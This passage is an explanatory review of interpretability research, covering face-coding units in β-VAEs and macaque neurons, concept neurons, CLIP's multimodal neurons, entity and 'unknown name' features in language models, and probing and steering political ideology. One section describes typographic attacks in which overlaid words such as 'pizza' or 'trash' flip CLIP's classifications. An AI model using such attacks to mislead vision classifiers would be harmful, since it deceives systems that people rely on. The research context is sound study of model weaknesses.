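The control most relevant to the rotation problem replaced the 159 neurons with random mixtures of their responses. Alignment dropped sharply, so the match depends on how the factors are divided among the actual neurons. If the brain's code were an arbitrary rotation, as the recognition network's seems to be, mixing the responses further should have made little difference.

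In another test, Higgins and colleagues paired each model unit with one neuron and used only the paired neurons to redraw 62 faces that the model had not trained on. The β-VAE needed 12 neurons, while the ordinary VAE needed 27 and the autoencoder 30. People who ranked the pictures preferred the β-VAE's to the autoencoder's, but did not significantly prefer them to the ordinary VAE's.

The match covers only part of what the neurons encode. For about 10 percent of them, a single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much of the variation as all 50 dimensions of the active appearance model combined. Across all the neurons, the β-VAE explained less of the activity than most baselines. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, from which the network could learn only some of the dimensions on which faces vary.

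Zhou and Klindt looked for a similar match between two monkeys, using recordings of 58 and 110 inferotemporal neurons. They predicted that a neuron with one clear meaning in one animal would be more likely to have a counterpart in the other. The correlations were in the predicted direction, at 0.158 and 0.135, but neither was statistically significant. The prediction held in all 12 comparisons among four artificial vision networks.

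### How many dimensions people can name

Higgins and colleagues tested whether the β-VAE's units have recognisable meanings. They changed one unit at a time from −3 to 3, leaving the others fixed, and showed the resulting faces to 300 people. Participants chose from 17 options, including age, gender, smiling and "none of the above". On average across 11 units, 32 percent chose the most popular label, compared with 12 percent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 percent for the least clear unit to 71 percent for the clearest.

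Some of the disagreement was between related labels, such as gender and hair length for some units and age and hair density for others. This may be partly a matter of wording, but it may also reflect the photographs. If women in the training set usually have longer hair, training without labels does little to make a network separate gender from hair length. A unit labelled "gender" would then represent a typical combination of features, and changing it would not change gender alone.

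Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, used a larger set of celebrity photographs. They trained 480 models and chose the one with the highest disentanglement score. It was a FactorVAE, which is related to the β-VAE but adds a separate penalty for dependence between units. The two researchers tried to label its 24 dimensions themselves, agreeing on 14 and keeping another two that only one of them could label. The 16 included head rotation, lighting, smiling, skin tone, gender appearance and several kinds of hair, but not age. The smile dimension sometimes also added sunglasses, probably because people who wore sunglasses in the photographs tended to smile.

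Soulos and Isik then used the dimensions to predict brain scans of four people, who had each seen about 8,000 faces. In two face-selective regions, the model did about as well as an ordinary VAE and better than VGG-Face, so making the dimensions easier to interpret reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. They also predicted the dimensions from the scans to identify which of two faces a person had seen. The eight dimensions relevant to identity, such as skin tone and face width, worked almost as well as all 24. The eight without clear labels did better than chance, but adding them to the identity dimensions did not improve the results.

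Several dimensions predicted activity in each brain region, so the scans did not show the one-to-one match reported for macaque neurons. This is unsurprising, since each point in a scan combines the activity of a very large number of neurons. But Soulos and Isik point out that only a handful of the macaque neurons aligned strongly with single dimensions, and they consider it an open question whether the primate face system is disentangled at all.

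It is also unclear whether human face perception is more like recognizing a face or redrawing it. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks of the same design with the judgments of 864 people, who arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. All six networks matched these judgments about equally well on random pairs of computer-generated frontal faces, so Guo and colleagues also chose pairs on which the networks' predictions differed.

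When the head angle varied, the best predictors on those pairs were a VAE trained on real photographs and a network trained to infer the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a picture. For random pairs of photorealistic faces, a recognition network trained on real photographs was the best predictor. So the training images matter as well as the objective. These judgments concern the distance between two faces in a whole layer, which tells us little about whether single units have separate meanings.

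### Separable but graded

The β-VAE shows that a factor can have its own unit without being a discrete symbol. Moving the age unit from −3 to 3 makes a face gradually older, with no abrupt switch from "young" to "old". An accurate representation of age, face width or head angle should change gradually, because the properties themselves vary by degrees.

Gender is a better test, since people usually sort faces into two categories. If a unit worked like a label, nearly all faces would have values close to one of two points, with few in between. But the β-VAE's training objective pulls each unit's values across all faces towards a single bell curve, with most faces in the middle. This design makes the units graded, just as the design of wav2vec 2.0 makes its codes discrete. The smoothness of the β-VAE's units therefore does not show that a network without this constraint would represent gender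 on a scale.

The evidence for causal use is stronger for the β-VAE's units than for the phonological and speaker directions in speech models. The β-VAE's decoder is part of the trained network and generates the face from the units, so changing a unit tests a connection the network normally uses. The evidence for the macaque neurons is only correlational, because nobody stimulated a "smile" neuron to see whether the animal's perception changed.

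The recognition network's representation of identity is largely invariant to viewpoint and lighting, but it is spread over the whole layer. Each person corresponds to a pattern of activation across the 512 units, so the network does not need a dedicated unit for each person, similar to a neuron that responds to one named individual. It can produce such a pattern for a stranger from a single photograph. Parde and colleagues did not test faces halfway between two people to see whether the activation jumps from one person's pattern to the other's.

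## Neurons and features for particular people

Face-recognition networks represent each person's identity across a whole layer, but some single neurons in the human brain respond mainly to one person. The best-known examples come from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), a study of eight people with epilepsy. Their doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find where the seizures began. In one patient, a neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of someone else as Catwoman.

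### Pictures and names in the brain

Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture drew a response, the researchers later showed three to eight different views of the same subject. They recorded 993 signals, each from one neuron or from a few that they could not tell apart. Of these signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded consistently to different views of the same subject. In 38 of those 51 cases, the subject was a person.

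Invariance between pictures and names was rarer. Only eight signals responded selectively to both pictures of a person and that person's written name, although the researchers tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions. The proportion was higher in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, where 86 of 314 selective neurons also responded to the written name of what their preferred picture showed. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, to her written and spoken name, and, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

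One of the signals from 2005 responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The response seems to have depended on what the patient thought the building was. A resemblance between the buildings could explain the response to the temple, but not to the words.

Neuroscientists call a neuron that stands for one familiar person a "grandmother cell", an idea that *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces to the 1960s. Quian Quiroga and colleagues do not claim to have found such cells, and one of their reasons is statistical. If a patient knew 10,000 people and things and each neuron stood for exactly one, a set of 94 pictures would include the right subject for fewer than 1 neuron in 100. Yet about 13 in 100 signals responded to at least one picture. The researchers improved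 the odds by choosing some pictures after interviewing the patient, but it is more likely that each neuron responds to several subjects. Some signals did respond to two. A neuron known for responding to the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

### Spider-Man and Donald Trump in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar neurons in CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One half of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and the other half does the same for text. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The study examined neurons near the end of the image half, which receives words only if they appear in the picture.

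OpenAI's announcement of the work describes two tools for finding out what a neuron responds to. Feature visualisation adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to increase the neuron's activation. Dataset examples are the images from a large collection that activate the neuron most. Both tools show only what the neuron responds to most strongly, which can make it seem more specific than it is. Goh and colleagues therefore also sampled images at every level of activation for some neurons, and labelled them without seeing the level. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that looking only at the strongest activations also makes the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seem too specific, because the text that activates it usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

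The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the character in costume, to comic-book drawings and to the written word "spider". It also responds to real spiders and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films, so it represents a cluster of related things.

The Donald Trump neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats, so it mixes the person with the politics. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images for this neuron and ran further tests on particular people and themes. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero:

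| Images | Response of the Trump neuron |
|---|---|
| All images with an activation above 30 | More than 90% relate to Trump |
| Close associates, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon | Positive, but weaker than for Trump |
| Black teenagers raising their fists | About −2.5 |
| Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. | −4 or lower |

The network sets this neuron's negative values to zero before later layers receive its output. The positive responses are graded. Goh and colleagues describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is "the tallest peak". The neuron is largely invariant to how a picture shows Trump, but it does not meet the test of discreteness, because a moderate activation could come from a picture of Pence or from an indirect reference to Trump.

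CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, rather than with a separate neuron for each person. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps represent Pence. Whether a person has their own neuron depends partly on chance and partly on how often they appear in the training data. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined.

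Places show the same pattern. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise that a personal photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The researchers could not find a "San Francisco" neuron, or break the city down into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspect that a direction or some more complex pattern represents it. The evidence that CLIP recognises the city is anecdotal, but the example shows why searching through single neurons cannot find everything a network represents.

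### Mistaking a word for the thing it names

Because many CLIP neurons respond to both a thing and its name, writing on a picture can change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues took a photograph that CLIP labelled as a chihuahua, with 17.5 percent probability, and overlaid the word "pizza" eight times. The label changed to "pizza", with 83.7 percent probability. They also overlaid words on 1,000 other photographs. Adding "trash" changed about 8 percent of the pixels and led a classifier built on CLIP to label 95 percent of the pictures as waste containers. Adding "meow" led it to label 47 percent as Siamese cats.

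A drawback of invariance is that a neuron that responds in the same way to a pizza and to the word "pizza" cannot indicate which is in the picture. A person who sees the word written across a dog also understands it, but attributes it to the writing rather than the animal. CLIP fails the binding test because it detects both a dog and "pizza" but does not reliably record that the dog is the subject of the photograph and "pizza" is a label on it. CLIP does retain some information about writing, since it also has neurons for letter patterns such as "-ing".

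The attacks suggest that CLIP uses these neurons, but they don't isolate the neurons' effect, because writing on a picture changes many activations at once. In a more direct test, Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activation of a neuron linked to an emotion, and found that the match with the word for that emotion improved.

One CLIP neuron responds to "thank you" and its French, German and Spanish equivalents, but the researchers found no case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning.

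### Known and unknown names in language models

A language model usually receives only a person's name, and it may or may not have learned any facts about that person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a distinction between known and unknown names in two families of language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

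The researchers then examined sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by taking the share of known names that activated it and subtracting the share of unknown names that did, reversing the subtraction for features that detect unknown names. They selected the features that scored well on all four types of name. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. These features represent whether the model has facts about a name rather than whose name it is.

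Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect a model's answers, using 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer almost every time. Steering with the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and could lead the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. This was a crude intervention, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations. But the researchers also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

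The study also suggests how the "unknown" feature works. Attention heads copy information from one position in a text to another, and some of them retrieve facts about a name. Steering with the feature made these fact-retrieving heads attend less to the name, even when the model had facts about it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method, circuit tracing, replaces part of the model with 30 million features that are easier to interpret and maps which features strengthen or suppress others on a particular prompt. The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers check the map by changing the features in the original model.

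When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude says that it has no record of an athlete by that name. A map of Claude's features suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow Claude to answer.

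Most of the interventions supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan question sometimes made Claude produce words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline to answer the Jordan question, and the other interventions had to be strong relative to the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they report that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

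This mechanism may explain some false answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised Karpathy's name, though it could not recall a paper by him. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

### A single neuron for Barack Obama

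Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons specific to 200 well-known people, places and works, mainly in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and measured each neuron's activation at the end of the name, relative to its activation on unrelated text. A neuron's score was

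(average activation)² / (standard deviation across phrases)

A neuron that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. The method therefore favours neurons that respond strongly whatever the phrase says about the person. Because it always returns a top-scoring neuron for each name, an intervention is needed to show that the neuron matters.

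In the first intervention, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the top neuron for Barack Obama by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Reversing a neuron's effect is a bigger change than removing that effect, so the drop may overstate how much the model depends on this neuron. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind, including 26 of the 48 for people.

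The second intervention replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activation for all names, and then activated a single neuron. The researchers used only the 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name. In 63.3 percent of cases, the model either gave the right answer or ranked its first word or word piece among the five most likely. With the average activation alone, or with another name's neuron, it did so in 1.8 percent. The researchers chose the best activation strength for each name from nine options, the highest of which was 200 times the neuron's normal distance from the average. They acknowledge that this may inflate the result.

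The same neuron had the top score for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", and another had the top score for "Paris" in several scripts. A symbol for a person or place must have this kind of invariance. Qwen2.5-7B also has a neuron for San Francisco that passed the first test. This doesn't show that language models have neurons for places and CLIP lacks them, because Yona and colleagues searched for a neuron for each name, while Goh and colleagues mostly started from neurons and worked out what they responded to.

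A few neurons respond to more than one name. Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. These neurons may be responding to the final word, since the researchers measured activation at the end of the name. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

The results were much weaker in other families of models, as the numbers of neurons that passed each test show:

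| Model | Passed the first test, out of 200 | Also passed the second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Therefore, not all language models have single neurons that give access to facts about a person. The other models may spread this information over many neurons, as CLIP seems to do for San Francisco.

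### Features that split as the dictionary grows

Sparse autoencoders can find directions that no single neuron represents, but the features they find depend on the size of the dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found that a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model recognised all of them when asked. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent a person or place.

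A larger dictionary can also divide a feature into narrower ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example from a model that turns texts into vectors. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active on at least 88 percent of the test words for each of four prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest equivalent still covered "ah" but only 24 to 39 percent of the words for each of the other prefixes, because "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own features. Similarly, a feature for jazz could stop responding to John Coltrane once he had a separate feature.

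Many researchers have taken such splitting to mean that features are unstable. Peng and colleagues argue instead that there is a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Under certain assumptions, they prove that a dictionary of size m recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i² and that C is 1. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so a dictionary of 10,000 is guaranteed to recover only about the 100 most common features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem guarantees.

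The theory predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary, and the feature for words starting with "a" did. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per text as the largest ones, so a tight limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, has separate features for music, jazz and John Coltrane.

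They also found that about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so some matched features may differ noticeably in meaning. Smaller dictionaries can also merge unrelated things. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, but the largest dictionary represented these separately.

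## A liberal-conservative axis read from the names of politicians

A politician's name may activate information in a language model about that person's party and views. The model could store this information separately for each politician, or it could place all politicians on one scale from liberal to conservative. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such a scale in three language models. Their probes ranked 552 US politicians quite accurately from the activations that the politicians' names produced. But the two American parties are now so far apart that a probe could rank politicians fairly well by detecting only their party.

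### How votes become scores

Kim and colleagues trained the probes on politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, a standard measure of ideology that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. The main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, compare their method to drawing a map from a table of driving distances. The "distance" between two legislators is the share of votes on which they disagree. If they vote differently on 200 of 500 bills, it is 0.40. Take four invented legislators and three votes:

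| | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cole | No | No | Yes |
| Diaz | No | No | No |

Ames disagrees with Boyd on one of the three votes, with Cole on two and with Diaz on all three. The only order on a line that fits these disagreements is Ames, Boyd, Cole, Diaz (or the reverse). Each vote has a cutting point on the line that separates the Yes votes from the No votes. For the second vote, it lies between Boyd and Cole. The calculation doesn't use the content of the bills, so researchers have to work out afterwards which end is liberal.

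Legislators don't always vote with their side of the cutting point, so the full method estimates probabilities. A legislator close to the cutting point is almost equally likely to vote either way, while one far from it is very likely to vote with their side. In the 1960s, the method needed a second dimension for civil rights, which divided the Democrats by region. By the 110th Congress, which began in 2007, a single dimension accounted for about 93 percent of voting choices.

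The scores can differ from a politician's reputation. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?*, a guide to the measure, explains that the measure cannot identify protest votes and that readers may find Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in unexpected places. If a left-wing Democrat votes against a Democratic bill because it does not go far enough, the method counts the vote as agreement with the Republicans.

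### One probe per attention head

The 552 politicians were the president and the members of the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including delegates and replacements. For each one, Kim and colleagues prompted the model to generate a statement by that person, "a politician in the United States", and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at the end of this prompt, before the model had written anything, so the text it had processed differed only in the name.

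The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, which is a retrained version of Llama-2. Each has 32 layers with 32 attention heads. Kim and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the output of each head, or 1,024 probes per model. They chose the weights θ to minimize

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

where x is the head's activation for a politician, y is the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits overfitting, which is a risk because each probe has 128 weights and only half of the 552 politicians to learn from. Kim and colleagues tested each probe on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success with the Spearman (rank) correlation between predicted and true scores.

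| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best nonlinear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best linear probe, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Average prediction of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| The same 32 heads applied to news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Most of the accurate heads were in the middle layers. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones, so a direction captures nearly all of the ordering these probes can find. When Kim and colleagues randomly reassigned the scores among the politicians, even the best of the 1,024 heads reached only about 0.15, so a lucky choice of head doesn't explain the accuracy on the real scores.

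### How far party alone would get

None of this shows whether the probes detect a graded ideology or a binary party label. A Pew Research Center analysis summarised by Axios (2022) found that the parties' scores stopped overlapping in the Senate in 2004 and that the gap has since widened in both chambers. By Pew's count, Congress had only about two dozen moderates, down from 160 in 1971–72.

By this report's own calculation, if the parties are equal in size and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, party accounts for 75 percent of the variance in politicians' left-to-right rank. When the ranks are scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. The Democrats' average rank is 0.25 and the Republicans' is 0.75, each 0.25 from the overall average, so the difference between the parties contributes a variance of 0.25² = 1/16. Party's share is therefore (1/16)/(1/12) = 75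 percent.

If two parties are the same size, a predictor that gives every member of a party the same value has a Spearman correlation of √0.75 ≈ 0.87 with the true order. One that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random has a correlation of 0.75. The second figure is the better benchmark because a linear probe gives each politician a slightly different value. A 55–45 split between the parties lowers this benchmark only to 0.74.

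If w is the average rank correlation within the parties, the overall correlation is

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25w

The estimated w would then be 0.42 for the best single head in Llama-2, 0.38 in Mistral and 0.44 in Vicuna. It would be 0.48, 0.46 and 0.54, respectively, for the 32-head averages. These estimates assume that the probes never place a Democrat to the right of a Republican. If they sometimes do, the correlations within the parties are probably higher. The paper and its appendix do not report the actual correlations within each party.

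On this estimate, party could account for most of the probes' success, but the probes also order politicians within each party moderately well. That order need not come from an understanding of anyone's views. The models' training data may have included the scores themselves, which Lewis, Poole and colleagues (2026) publish online in *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data*. It may also have included text that reflects politicians' reputations. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys (2025)* describes research in which the language model GPT was asked directly to place senators on an ideological scale, and its answers correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE. The paper argues that such measures are closer to how people perceive politicians than to how politicians behave.

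The paper's controls do not separate party from ideology either. Shuffling scores among all the politicians removes both kinds of information, whereas shuffling them only within each party would have isolated the ideological differences among its members. Comparing linear with nonlinear probes does not help, because a linear probe can detect a party label as easily as a graded scale.

In another control, Kim and colleagues cubed the scores before training the probes, which keeps members in the same order but stretches the differences between extreme ones. The share of variance that Llama-2's best probe explained fell from 82 to 61 percent. A party label alone would produce a similar drop, so this is not clear evidence that the model represents the original scale. For example, if scores were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.6 on each side of zero, party would explain 96 percent of the variance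 in the scores and 78 percent in their cubes.

A third transformation replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order. The best probes still reached 0.53 to 0.56. Party may partly explain this, because the transformation turns a score of −0.4 into 0.76 and a score of 0.5 into −0.96, so many Democrats and Republicans remain far apart.

### From politicians to newspapers, foreign parties and essays

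To test whether the probes had learned more than facts about members of Congress, Kim and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to 400 US news outlets. They prompted for a statement from a news source and began the answer with the outlet's name and "reported that". The company Ad Fontes Media had rated each outlet's slant using panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst.

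The correlations of 0.720 to 0.798 show that the models represent politicians and news outlets partly along the same direction. This is good evidence against the models storing an unconnected record for each politician. It is weaker evidence that the direction is a graded scale, since a predictor given only which half of the ranking each outlet was in would reach 0.75. However, that benchmark is harder to reach with news outlets, because an outlet near the centre has no party label to recall. The models may also have stored the reputations of well-known outlets such as Fox News.

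The direction transferred less well to other countries. For 411 political parties outside the US, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and a standard left–right rating was 0.531. It was 0.845 or higher in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but weaker or negative in some other countries. The national figures are based on few parties, and a party's name, unlike a person's, often reveals its politics.

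Kim and colleagues also used the probes to predict the political slant of each word in essays about issues such as abortion. In their examples, passages about the benefits of immigration scored as liberal and passages about its problems as conservative, even without a politician's name for the model to draw on. They leave systematic evaluation to future work. The essays' average score was slightly conservative in all three models, although raters judged other texts by the same models to be somewhat liberal. The two sets of texts came from different prompts, but the mismatch suggests that zero on the politician scale may not mark the political centre in an essay.

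### Steering what the model writes

To test whether the models use these directions when they write, Kim and colleagues shifted the activations of the most predictive attention heads along their probes' directions during generation, scaling each shift to the typical variation of the head's activations. Negative values of the strength, α, should make the text more liberal and positive values more conservative. They generated 1,134 essays, one for each combination of seven strengths from −30 to 30, six head counts from 16 to 96, nine policy issues and three models. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40 percent of the texts were coherent.

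GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. Its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters (intraclass correlation 0.91), though this comparison covered only 21 essays. When 64 or more heads were steered, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Opposite values of α moved the slant in opposite directions, so damage from a large intervention cannot explain these correlations. Steering had the most reliable effect on essays about immigration and abortion.

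The steering also worked on a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike that were too recent for Llama-2 to have read about. Kim and colleagues gave the model neutral descriptions of both, and the correlations with α were 0.479 and 0.470. In the examples they print, the model supports the energy law whichever way they steer it, but it stresses marginalized communities when steered left and reliance on foreign energy when steered right. Llama-2 could not have remembered any politician's position on these events, so the direction must affect how the model frames new material politically.

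A high probe score did not guarantee that steering a head would change the slant of the text. In Llama-2, one head in layer 26 was the seventh most predictive, with a correlation of 0.840. Yet steering heads in layers 22 to 32 barely changed the slant (−0.022), while steering earlier heads did change it (0.540). The late heads contain information about ideology, but they may come too late in the network to influence the text.

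The average slant changed steadily with α, much as voicing did when Choi and colleagues steered WavLM. However, the average over many essays would also rise steadily if each essay flipped from liberal to conservative at a different value of α. One example suggests that a single text can mix the two positions. Llama-2, steered towards the conservative side, wrote that people should be able to marry regardless of gender, then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

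Steering the models towards the liberal side also made their essays on gun control and climate change longer, so political slant was not fully separable from length. Kim and colleagues suggest that liberals and conservatives may argue in different styles, in which case the models could have learned slant and length together.

### European politicians and names spelled backwards

A student thesis from Brown University offers further evidence on what the probes detect. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 and extended it to 695 members of the European Parliament who served from 1999 to 2004. Their scores came from the same kind of analysis of votes. The best heads reached these correlations:

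| | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th US Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US names, reversal task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Nourji's suggested explanations for the gap include that less English text discusses individual European members and that European left–right politics may not match the American axis. The age of the European data does not explain it, because three US Congresses from the same period gave correlations of 0.798 to 0.874. Since 57 percent of the European members had right-leaning scores, the calculation above implies that knowing only which side of zero each member was on would give a correlation of about 0.73. The probes did worse than that, probably because the models have few facts about many of these members, and a general axis cannot place someone the model has no information about.

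Nourji trained new probes on the European members, so these results don't show whether the American direction would order them correctly. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' test with foreign parties.

The third row of the table comes from a control in which the model only had to spell a US politician's name backwards. Although this task has nothing to do with politics, the probes could still recover much of the ideological ranking, with correlations close to the 0.75 that party alone would give. This suggests that when the model processes a familiar name, it represents the person's party whether or not the task requires it, much as it represents whether it has any facts about the person. Names can also be clues to ethnicity or gender, which are related to party. Nourji therefore recommends repeating the test with the names of people who are not politicians.

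The political prompt raised the correlation by 0.08 to 0.20 over the reversal task. The increase could come from a more graded representation of ideology, or the prompt may simply make the model retrieve more facts about the person.

To test whether the same heads predict ideology in both parliaments, Nourji then ranked each model's heads by how well they predicted the American scores and again by how well they predicted the European ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Their correlations with the ranking from the reversal task were lower, at 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji interprets this as evidence of a partly shared structure for political ideology.

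The wording of the prompts may explain some of the overlap. The American and European prompts are nearly identical requests for a politician's statement, while the reversal prompt sets a completely different task. Heads that collect facts about a named speaker would rank highly in both political conditions even if they did not represent a general liberal-conservative axis. Training the probes on another fact, such as the politician's age, while keeping the political prompt would help to distinguish the effect of the wording from a shared axis. The same head could also represent American and European ideology along unrelated directions, since each head's output in Llama-2 has 128 dimensions.

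### Judging bias and choosing a candidate

A general axis should also affect political tasks other than writing opinions. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered the same three models as Nourji while they classified 240 short policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 members of Congress.

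Llama-2 labelled most of the statements conservative when Zhang steered it to the left, and most of them liberal when Zhang steered it to the right. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since a moderate statement looks conservative from the far left. The correlation between the steering strength α and the average label was between −0.72 and −0.99 for Llama-2, depending on the number of heads. Each correlation uses only seven averages, one per strength, so it shows that the effect was consistent, not that it was large. Qwen-2.5 followed the same pattern in four of five settings. Llama-3.1 did the opposite in four of five, labelling more statements liberal when steered to the left. The direction therefore affects this task in all three models, but one cannot predict from the probe alone which way the labels will move.

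Steering had much less effect on simulated votes. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. All three models chose Biden almost regardless of the steering when answering as a liberal. When answering as a conservative, Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction and Qwen-2.5 hardly changed, while Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right.

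Zhang concludes that models may represent political ideology in several partly separate structures, and that training for socially acceptable answers may also make votes resistant to steering. But the prompt had already assigned the model a political identity, so steering may have had little room to change the votes. The experiment would be more informative without an assigned identity. It shows that the direction does not control every politically relevant answer, but it does not show that voting depends on a different axis.

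Zhang (2026) extended the work to pictures in a master's thesis with the same main title. In Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images, Zhang trained the probes on politicians' names and applied them to 550 official portraits of members of Congress. The average score for a portrait correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. This is some evidence of invariance between names and faces, similar to CLIP's response to both pictures of Trump and his name. But Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise some of the politicians, and that the probe cannot fully separate ideology from party or from recognition of the person.

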